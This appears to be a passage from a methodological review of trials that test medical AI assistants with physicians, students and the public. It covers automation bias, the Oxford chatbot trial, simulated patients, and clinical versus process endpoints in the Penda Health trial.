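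Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice altered to include errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the drop on them was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect the other participants, the drop on those cases among doctors who consulted it was closer to 40 points.

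These numbers cannot be used as the loss in the formula, because both studies compared wrong advice with right advice, and that difference is the gain plus the loss. With the invented values of 20 and 30, the difference would be 50 points. Separating the two requires a group that gets no advice, so neither study shows that doctors would have been better off without AI. The investigators also chose the error rates, 30% in the main mammography set and 50% in the flawed set in Pakistan. An estimate of net benefit has to use the assistant's real accuracy.

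*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used the same design to test a remedy. All 72 doctors could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The effect could be smaller in practice. Other models may easily spot an error that a person planted, but they can also make the same mistakes as ChatGPT-5.1, and the light would then wrongly show green.

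Planting errors deceives the participants, so investigators should do it only where it cannot affect patients, using invented cases or records of care that has already ended. An ethics board should review the plan. Investigators can warn in the consent form that the AI may be wrong without saying where. This barely reduces realism, because commercial chatbots usually carry the same warning.

Participants need a debriefing that identifies the false advice, gives the correct answers and explains the deception. They should also be able to withdraw their data. Debriefing doctors also protects patients, since a doctor who accepted a wrong treatment in the study might later use it in a clinic.

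False advice needs correcting just as much when the model makes the errors itself. The physicians in the dermatology study never learned which recommendations were wrong, and the paper describes no debriefing.

Deception can also conflict with openness about methods. Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered the trial in Pakistan before it began and put the number of flawed cases in a hidden field. But anyone could read in the public summary that some recommendations would contain deliberate errors. The registration records approval by a university review board but does not mention debriefing, though investigators often leave such details to the full protocol.

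### Why medical students gained so much

The physicians in dermatology gained 12 points. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, the share of correct top diagnoses was 45 points higher with ChatGPT-4o than without it. The trial used only three cases, and results varied greatly between them.

| Case | Correct with the model (of 34) | Correct in the control group (of 34) | Difference |
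|---|---|---|---|
| Granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels | 29 | 0 | +29 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 18 | 19 | −1 |
| Lupus | 32 | 14 | +18 |
| **All cases** | **79 of 102** | **33 of 102** | **+46** |

The lupus counts are calculated from the totals, because the paper repeats the overall percentages for that case. Nearly two-thirds of the effect comes from the first case. Without it, the difference would be 25 points, still large but much closer to other results.

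The students' inexperience explains part of the gain. Nobody in the control group ranked the blood-vessel disease first, though nearly all participants used Google. An experienced rheumatologist would have had less room to improve. Many students in the control group also came close to the right answer. When answers graded "plausible" were counted along with those graded "correct", the shares were 86.3% with the assistant and 77.5% without it, and the difference shrank from 45 points to 9.

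The conditions also favoured the model. Students received a ready-made prompt, and staff made sure they entered the whole case. The students answered each case once before consulting the model, so they had two attempts and spent 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 in the control group. The cases came from public teaching material, which the model may have seen in training. However, easy cases cannot fully explain the result, because the symptom checker Ada did not significantly improve students' diagnoses in an earlier trial with the same three cases.

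The arthritis case shows how a comparison between arms can hide harm. In the arm that used the model, 25 of the 34 students had the right diagnosis beforehand, and only 18 did afterwards. The patient was 20, and the model usually suggested juvenile arthritis, which one student had chosen before using it and 13 chose after. The control group happened to do worse on this case than the model group had done before using the model, so the final difference between the arms was only one student. Two students asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer.

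The arthritis case is also why students using the model outperformed the model alone, which was right 71.6% of the time. The model was right in 67 of 68 attempts at the other two cases but in only six of 34 at arthritis, which many students already knew.

Students' average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10 after they consulted the model. More confident students were more often right before consulting it, but confidence no longer predicted accuracy afterwards. This makes it harder for people to judge when to rely on the model, because they partly use their own confidence to decide whether to accept advice.

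### Trials of practising physicians

The best-known trial of physicians found almost no benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested GPT-4 with 50 American physicians in late 2023. All of them could use their normal reference tools, and half could also use GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Graders scored the physicians' final diagnosis, the evidence they gave for and against each possible diagnosis, and the next steps they proposed.

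The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8), which does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than the control group (2 to 30). Many people concluded that the doctors had ignored GPT-4's better diagnoses, which would produce such a result, but the trial did not test for this. Differences in prompting could also have contributed, because the researchers refined the prompt used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own and 14 of the 50 had used a chatbot at most once.

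GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials with related models had more favourable results. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. This result does not necessarily conflict with the diagnosis trial, because choosing a treatment plan differs from making a diagnosis.

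*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the same six diagnostic cases with 70 physicians. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the physician's, list where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered before consulting it scored 75% initially and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%.

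Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design rather than a better underlying model. That is possible, but the evidence is weaker than the word "randomised" suggests. The trial randomised only whether the AI's opinion came first or second, and those two groups did not differ significantly. The 75% comes from the second group's first attempts, not from a separate group without AI. The physicians were also more used to chatbots than those in the 2024 trial. Almost all said that the AI's recommendations increased their confidence, but such impressions can be unreliable. METR's developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had not.

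Physicians who answered before consulting the AI pasted their answers into the chat, and this changed the AI's own answers. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. If the AI copies a physician's mistake, it gives false reassurance when the physician most needs correction. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12.

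### From written cases to patients

Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not support using a model for diagnosis without a physician, because written cases come with the findings already gathered. In a clinic, the model may receive an incomplete or misleading account. If this reduced CORA's accuracy from 87.5% to 70%, and physicians relied on it as before, the net gain would fall from 11.8 points to about 6.

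The choice of cases matters as much. Goh and colleagues deliberately avoided simple cases, but in ordinary practice many patients have conditions that the doctor recognises at once, so even perfect advice would add little for them. Teaching cases can instead be too easy if they describe a disease more clearly than real patients do. McKinney and colleagues recommend using consecutive patients, which includes both routine and ambiguous cases. They also advise giving the model only information available at that point in the patient's care. A record that mentions antibiotics, for example, reveals that someone already suspected an infection.

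Doctors may rely on an assistant more or less than study volunteers do. A doctor with a patient in the room can check a doubtful suggestion by asking another question, and has more reason to do so than a volunteer. But the doctor may be in a hurry, and an assistant that is rarely wrong gives people little practice at catching its errors. Over-reliance occurs in real care. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read heart tracings that wrongly indicated atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

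*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients, using the assistant in a random selection of them. The doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The comparison favoured the assistant because the cases were deliberately hard and the doctors could not look anything up. The assistant is a product of one author's company.

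In the other consultations, the assistant still produced suggestions but the doctors could not see them, which shows how often doctors make the same mistake as the assistant without its influence. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. The 17-point difference is the estimate of over-reliance, though it was not statistically significant. Counting every agreement with a wrong suggestion that doctors could see as over-reliance would have more than tripled that estimate.

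Investigators could also use hidden suggestions with real patients, since the method doesn't require false advice. They would need a rule for intervening when a hidden suggestion revealed a danger the doctor had missed.

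## Members of the public using an assistant

A doctor who consults an assistant knows which symptoms matter and can often tell when an answer is wrong. Most members of the public cannot reliably do either, yet many ask chatbots for help with decisions that affect their safety. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots that advise patients, cites KFF's March poll, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

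### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford studied such decisions between August and October 2024. They recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online studies. They paid each participant £2.25 and stratified every arm to resemble the UK population.

Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, written as if the reader were the patient. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and each scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. They then said which healthcare service they needed and named the medical conditions they based that choice on.

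Participants in three arms had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The team collected 600 responses in each arm.

Two groups of doctors set the right answers. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the best of five actions: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario suggested, and the researchers accepted any condition on the combined list. Scoring was therefore generous for conditions, since one match was enough, but strict for actions, since choosing the emergency department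 instead of an ambulance counted as wrong.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Control group | About 45–48% | About 43% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), and the percentage range in the table follows from that ratio. The analysis treats each person's two answers as independent. Even if every participant had gotten both answers right or both wrong, the interval would widen only to about 1.3 to 2.3.

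The arms did not differ significantly in the choice of action. The confidence interval for each comparison extends nearly 6 points on either side of the observed difference, so a modest gain or loss remains possible. People in every arm tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

### Where the right answers went

The conversations show where correct answers were lost. When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, or about 69%. Participants then reported one in fewer than 35% of cases. So in about 26 of every 100 cases, the right answer never came up in the conversation, and in about another 34 it came up but the participant did not report it.

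To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of these participants mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

In the most alarming example, two people described the brain bleed to GPT-4o in similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, the classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. Bean and colleagues treat the different advice as evidence that models respond inconsistently to similar messages, but the missing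 detail may explain it. A safe assistant would still have asked the first person whether the headache came on suddenly.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model went wrong by focusing on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the case. In two others, it gave the right answer first, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. One model gave a user part of an American phone number and recommended the Australian emergency line.

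The second loss occurred because the models mixed correct suggestions with wrong ones. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers contained 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct. Conditions picked at random from the models' suggestions would have been correct 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

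Participants' explanations suggest why. One relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could offer. But some people handled errors well. When the model misread the symptoms in a conversation about kidney-stone pain, the user led it back to the right conclusion.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

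Bean and colleagues also ran two cheaper tests that a developer might have used instead of a trial. In the first, the models answered 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions. They usually passed, but a model's score was only weakly related to how well its users did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users were right.

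Noise explains some of the lack of correlation, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned bleeding around the brain, but it does not explain why the models scored so much higher than their users. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, so it skips both steps at which participants lost information.

The second test replaced the participants with GPT-4o. The researchers gave it each scenario, told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best action 57.3% of the time, far more often than real people. Their choices were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

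The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for choice of action, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. These results come from one simulator with one set of instructions, and a better one might predict difficulty more accurately.

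Tests with simulated patients also overstated a benefit in a Chinese trial. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested training videos for people about to use a medical chatbot. The videos raised a five-point score by 1.25 points with simulated patients, but by 0.61 with real people.

One reason for such errors is that models playing patients communicate more clearly than real patients do. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) compared several models with real patients in Chinese conversations and found the models too polite, orderly and medically coherent. Simulated patients like these would rarely leave out basic details such as where the pain is.

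Developers keep using simulated users because real ones are expensive and hard to recruit. *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots should respond to health misinformation, gives this reason. Its human raters checked whether each simulated user kept to an assigned level of health literacy and belief. That check can show that the simulator follows its instructions, but not that people with low health literacy talk that way. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 powered the triage tool, the simulated patient and the automated judge. The three could share the same blind spots, so it was important that human raters also took part.

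*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes a better check, which compares simulated conversations with real ones. But this requires real conversations, and the public collections it uses may not reflect how people talk to chatbots today. Simulated users are still valuable for finding dangerous replies before anyone is at risk, but developers have to study real people to learn what they will do with the advice.

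### Objections to the Oxford result

The models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. For naming conditions, that knowledge could add at most about 5 points, because the 2024 models were already right about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario. Any larger gain would have to come from better questions or clearer answers.

An earlier result supports this reading. The medical students who did so well in rheumatology used GPT-4o, as did one of the Oxford arms, but staff had made sure the students entered the whole case, and the students' training helped them judge the reply. The objection is stronger for the choice of action. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so better advice could have helped even if people had communicated no better.

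Another problem is that the participants were not ill and worked from written scenarios. A real patient can answer follow-up questions that a scenario does not cover, and has more reason than a paid volunteer to keep asking. But participants could reread a complete description of their symptoms, which someone frightened or in pain cannot do, and many still left out important parts. Real patients might therefore leave out more or less information than the participants did. The scenarios also concerned common conditions, which public health websites cover well, and a chatbot might have a greater advantage with rare ones.

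The control group was free to search the web, and some readers object to this. The comparison is realistic, but it means the trial does not show that a chatbot is worse than no help. The trial also does not show how a chatbot compares with a doctor, although the University of Oxford (2026) quoted the study's lead doctor in its announcement as saying that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician".

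AI summaries were also less common in search results when the control group searched, so a repeat of the trial today would need to block those summaries.

A less obvious weakness is that the result applies only to working chatbots. A technical fault stopped the chatbot replying to some people in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 arms, and the researchers replaced 98 participants. The fault cannot explain the poor results, because users in the unaffected Command R+ arm also did worse than the control group at naming conditions.

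### Newer models

Tests of more recent models suggest that incomplete descriptions still lead to wrong answers. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* reports on research that gave patient cases to versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. The models were wrong 80% of the time when they had limited information early in a case, but did well once they had fuller information.

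*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients first say and what a model needs to know the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients. The paper therefore tests whether recent models ask the important questions first and correct unsafe plans. These are sensible things to measure, and systems such as AMIE already interview the patient before suggesting anything. But asking good questions addresses only the preformulation gap, and the user still has to recognise the right answer and act on it.

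Neither study tested the newer models with members of the public, so they cannot establish whether the gap between models and users has narrowed. A large Chinese trial could help establish this. According to its registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, researchers randomly assigned adults to look up one of 48 written cases with DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial had a target of 6,360 participants and ran from April to July 2025. Participants gave a diagnosis and a level of care before and after using their tool. The researchers also gave the cases to 33 doctors and to four models working alone, which would allow the same step-by-step comparison as in the Oxford study.

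The entry, last updated in November 2025, gives no results. The researchers planned to exclude people who finished implausibly fast, but set the limit at three minutes for the search group and six for the DeepSeek group. A person who took four minutes would be included in the search group but excluded from the DeepSeek group. If people who hurry make more mistakes, this would bias the comparison in DeepSeek's favor. The rules also exclude anyone who answered "don't know", although such a trial should count failure to reach an answer as an outcome.

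### ChatGPT against a symptom checker

A German trial removed the first loss and still found no overall benefit from ChatGPT. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 600 people recruited through Prolific in March 2024. Each read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, then chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and looking after the problem at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and chose again.

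The researchers gave ChatGPT the full description with a standard question. For Ada, three people entered the symptoms separately, and participants saw the majority result. Participants did not type anything into either tool, so the trial measured only what they did with the advice.

Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada and barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%. The published percentages can be turned back into numbers of people:

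| Right level of care | Ada: right before | Ada: right after | ChatGPT: right before | ChatGPT: right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| See a doctor | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 |
| Care at home | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 |
| **All** | **160 of 301** | **194 of 301** | **164 of 299** | **162 of 299** |

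People's average accuracy barely changed with ChatGPT, but their choices became more cautious. Five more people recognised an emergency and three more correctly chose a doctor, but ten fewer correctly chose to stay at home. If catching one emergency is worth more than two needless appointments, ChatGPT helped on balance. But the improvement in emergencies was not statistically significant, and the 22 people who judged emergencies probably saw only two of the 27 descriptions. Ada's advantage came almost entirely from people who could safely stay at home.

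Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who had used one of the tools. Some said a list of very different or frightening possibilities had confused them, so they chose more urgent care to be safe. This fits the trial, in which 39 people raised their estimate of urgency after seeing ChatGPT's advice and 11 lowered it.

The paper concludes that users often resist wrong advice, but the counts behind this claim are inconsistent. It lists 170 people who were wrong at first and then received correct advice from Ada, although only 141 of the 301 people in that arm were wrong at first. The before-and-after totals are consistent, so the main result does not depend on these counts.

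### A chatbot designed with its community

Li and colleagues designed their chatbot, P&P Care, to prevent communication failures. It ran on GPT-4o mini and served Chinese communities with few doctors. Twelve patients, eight carers and 16 health workers helped plan it, partly by swapping roles with the researchers. Many said they did not know how to begin a conversation or what information the chatbot needed. The team made the chatbot ask its own questions and made instructional videos of up to 30 seconds. It added speech input after 12 of 20 pilot patients said they preferred to talk.

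In March 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,202 people in 11 provinces to use the chatbot with or without the videos, and analysed data from 2,113 of them. As in Google's trial on preparing for appointments, both groups had a chatbot, so the trial measured only the effect of adding the videos. The researchers had ruled out a usual-care group because doctors were scarce and reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

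The main outcome was "objective awareness of health needs", which trained assessors scored from each conversation without knowing which arm the person was in. The average was 2.95 out of 5 with the videos and 2.34 without them. But the assessors were scoring how people talked to the chatbot, which is what the videos taught. Conversations in the video arm were also 22% longer, which gave people more opportunity to show awareness. When participants rated their own awareness, the arms did not differ significantly (3.79 and 3.72).

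Li and colleagues suggest that the videos brought people's self-assessment closer to their real understanding. The data are equally consistent with people saying more without understanding more. Asking participants what they would do next, and comparing their answers with a doctor's judgement, would have helped to separate the two explanations. The Oxford trial did this, and its results show why people's decisions are a better endpoint than their impressions of a conversation. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, even though they had done worse at naming conditions.

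The paper also claims that P&P Care outperforms ordinary care, based on 110 recorded conversations from clinics and 110 from a telemedicine service. Clinicians rated the chatbot's diagnoses at 4.13 out of 5 when patients had seen the videos, and the clinics' at 2.86. However, patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, and the comparison mainly favors whichever kind of care puts more into words. The clinic conversations averaged about 260 words, compared with about 1,500 for the chatbot. Doctors also examined the patient in 39% of the clinic visits, and a transcript captures little of what they learned from the exam.

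### Recruiting people who resemble the users

Li and colleagues did better at recruitment than at choosing an endpoint. Local team members who spoke the dialect invited residents aged 20 to 80. The participants in the analysis had an average age of 44.5, and 59% lived in rural areas. The German participants, who came from an online panel, averaged about 31.

The videos raised the score by 0.76 points among people aged 40 or over and by 0.38 among younger people. If four in five participants had been under 40, which could easily happen with an online panel, the average gain would have been about 0.46 instead of 0.61.

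A sample that matches the population by age and sex can still be unrepresentative. The Oxford sample was demographically similar to the UK population, but everyone in it had signed up for online studies and could complete one. Researchers can easily overlook health literacy, which affects what people tell a chatbot and how they interpret its reply. In *ReLay* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of medical research for lay readers, all participants correctly answered a test question about reducing risk. *ReLay* acknowledges that they may have been more health-literate than the public.

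Studies of people with real illnesses have the same difficulty. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed Chinese patients who used language models over four weeks of medical visits. It recruited them online and required that they had used such models before. Seven people dropped out, and the researchers excluded ten more whose diary entries were too brief or irrelevant. The remaining 25 rated their AI literacy at 5.8 out of 7 on average. People who write very little in a diary may also write very little to a chatbot, and they are the users most likely to leave out a symptom.

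Investigators can reduce this bias by recruiting through clinics, community groups or local staff, and by offering speech input or help with the device if the real product will have them. They should measure both health literacy and skill with AI before randomisation, and may need to recruit extra older or less literate users to get precise results for those groups.

### Reading the transcripts

Without transcripts, the Oxford trial would have shown that chatbots did not help, but not why. A developer could have responded by training the model on more medicine, even though a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, which was enough to identify several kinds of failure but too few to say how common each one was. For the larger counts, they used GPT-4o to find every condition a model had mentioned. This made it practical to analyse 1,800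 conversations, but it also counted conditions mentioned only in passing.

Human raters also need agreed rules. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) reused the longest Oxford conversations from two of the scenarios to judge how well the models communicated. Two raters, who did not know which model they were reading, applied a scale designed for doctors. When a model failed to respond, one rater interpreted this as a technical fault and the other as hostility. Training like that given to Google's Fitbit raters would probably resolve some of these differences.

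That reanalysis was possible because Bean and colleagues had published all the conversations, which they could do partly because the participants were describing invented illnesses. Li and colleagues, whose participants discussed their own health, kept the conversations private. Investigators running trials with real patients will often have to do the same, so they need to plan the transcript analysis in advance and get consent for outside researchers to check it under secure conditions.

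## Clinical endpoints and the number of patients they need

Most of the medical trials described so far scored decisions, diagnoses or conversations. They cannot show whether anyone's health improved, because a patient can recover after a wrong decision or get worse after a right one. Measuring changes in health requires a clinical endpoint, which is an outcome in the patient, such as symptoms, treatment failure, hospital admission or death. A process measure assesses how the work is done, for example by rating the quality of a treatment plan.

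Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an assistant called AI Consult on both kinds of endpoint. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a quality-improvement study of almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that began four days after that study ended. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and Nature Medicine published the results in June 2026.

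### From notes to deaths

The two studies show roughly how often each outcome occurs at Penda when clinicians work without AI Consult. The figure for deaths combines both arms of the trial because only six patients died.

| Endpoint | Frequency | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the treatment plan, as judged by a physician | About 57% of visits | Available tests and drugs, how much the clinician writes down |
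| Patient not feeling better after eight days | 4.3% | The natural course of the illness, whether the patient takes the medicine |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | The same, and whether the patient seeks more care |
| Hospital admission or death within 14 days | 0.4% | How ill the patient was on arrival, access to a hospital |
| Death | About 0.06% | The same, and the quality of the hospital's care |

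The 57% follows from the earlier study's finding that AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 12.7%, or one fewer error for every 13.9 visits. Physicians found an error they considered clinically meaningful in more than half of ordinary visits, yet only about 4% of the patients Penda reached by phone were not feeling better. Many illnesses seen in primary care pass whatever the clinician does, and some of the errors may have been gaps in the notes. The 4% also excludes the more than 60% of patients who did not respond to the call.

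A death matters far more than a poor treatment plan, but at Penda it was roughly 900 times rarer. The assistant also has less control over it. McKinney and colleagues describe the same trade between endpoints that investigators can clearly attribute to a model and endpoints such as mortality, which mean more but have many other causes. A simple product shows how the effect shrinks along the way:

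reduction in bad outcomes = (share of errors prevented) × (share of bad outcomes caused by such errors).

Suppose treatment errors cause half of all treatment failures, and the errors that AI Consult prevents are as dangerous as the rest. Preventing 13% of errors would then reduce failures by 0.13 × 0.5 = 6.5%, from 2.0% of patients to 1.87%.

### The randomised trial at Penda

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and usually works without a doctor. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o inside the clinics' record-keeping software. It checked the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. Officers received advice without having to ask and could ignore it. The control group used the same software with AI Consult switched off.

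The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the control group. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and neither the patients nor the callers knew which group the officer was in.

The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription, a life-threatening event, and death. Two Kenyan family physicians from a panel of six reviewed each reported event without knowing the patient's trial arm. Combining these events gives the trial more failures to compare but counts a return visit for a lingering cough the same as a death.

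Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control arm. The odds ratios below are adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. A value above 1 means the outcome was more likely with AI Consult.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
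| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |

Based on 2,000 visits, the panel preferred the notes and plans that officers produced with AI Consult, but the trial did not establish that patients did better. The interval for treatment failure excludes the 50% reduction that the researchers designed the trial to detect.

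Spending on antibiotics was slightly lower with AI Consult, at $3.71 per patient against $3.85. The adjusted saving was 15 cents (confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), while running the model cost 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system. Agweyu and colleagues did this analysis after the trial and did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

Patients were equally satisfied in both arms. Independent reviewers judged that AI Consult had caused none of the 27 hospital admissions or six deaths during the study.

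The endpoint could have missed some benefits. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, describes a four-month-old boy. A Penda officer thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, his cold might have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success.

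### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests fewer failures. The results probably differ because the two arms drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with it and 585 saw one without. Zimmerman supplied 23% of the AI Consult arm but only 9% of the control arm. If its patients were sicker or more likely to return, the AI Consult arm would have had more failures even if the assistant helped.

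An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Control: failures | Control: rate | Assistant: failures | Assistant: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 45 of 3,000 | 1.5% | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Clinic 2 | 35 of 1,000 | 3.5% | 84 of 3,000 | 2.8% |
| **Both** | **80 of 4,000** | **2.0%** | **96 of 4,000** | **2.4%** |

The assistant reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the assistant than without it because most patients in the assistant group attend the clinic where failures are more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this bias.

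Agweyu and colleagues do not report failure rates by clinic, so this explanation is an inference. Differences between officers could also contribute. The researchers had planned to adjust for both clinic and officer in the main analysis, so they did not choose the adjustment to improve a disappointing result. Still, an estimate that changes direction with adjustment warrants less confidence than one that barely changes. WEMU reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", which comes from the adjusted odds ratio, without mentioning that the raw failure rate was slightly higher.

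The estimate favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

Two smaller problems affect the count of patients. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI Consult arm and 29 in the control arm. There were only 196 failures in total, so these losses could matter if those patients did badly. The researchers also call the main analysis intention-to-treat, but they left out 254 visits that did not follow the protocol, for example because an officer from the other arm was involved. They left out similar numbers from the two arms (130 and 124), so this probably made little difference.

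### Why the trial randomised clinicians

Randomising each patient would have spread the arms evenly across clinics. But officers would then have had AI Consult for some patients and not others, and they could have applied what they learned from using it to the patients they saw without it.

The earlier study suggests that officers with AI Consult learned to avoid some mistakes before it warned them. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over 11 weeks, while the share stayed at 45% to 50% among officers without access, for whom the software ran silently. In a trial that randomised patients, this learning would have improved care in both arms and hidden part of the benefit.

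This was a cluster-randomised trial, meaning that it randomised groups of patients. Each cluster was everyone one officer treated. Randomising whole clinics would also have kept colleagues from sharing what they learned with the other arm. But with only 16 clinics serving different populations, chance could easily have produced very unequal arms. Randomising officers was a reasonable compromise, although some advice probably still passed between colleagues. In the earlier study, one officer reported that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

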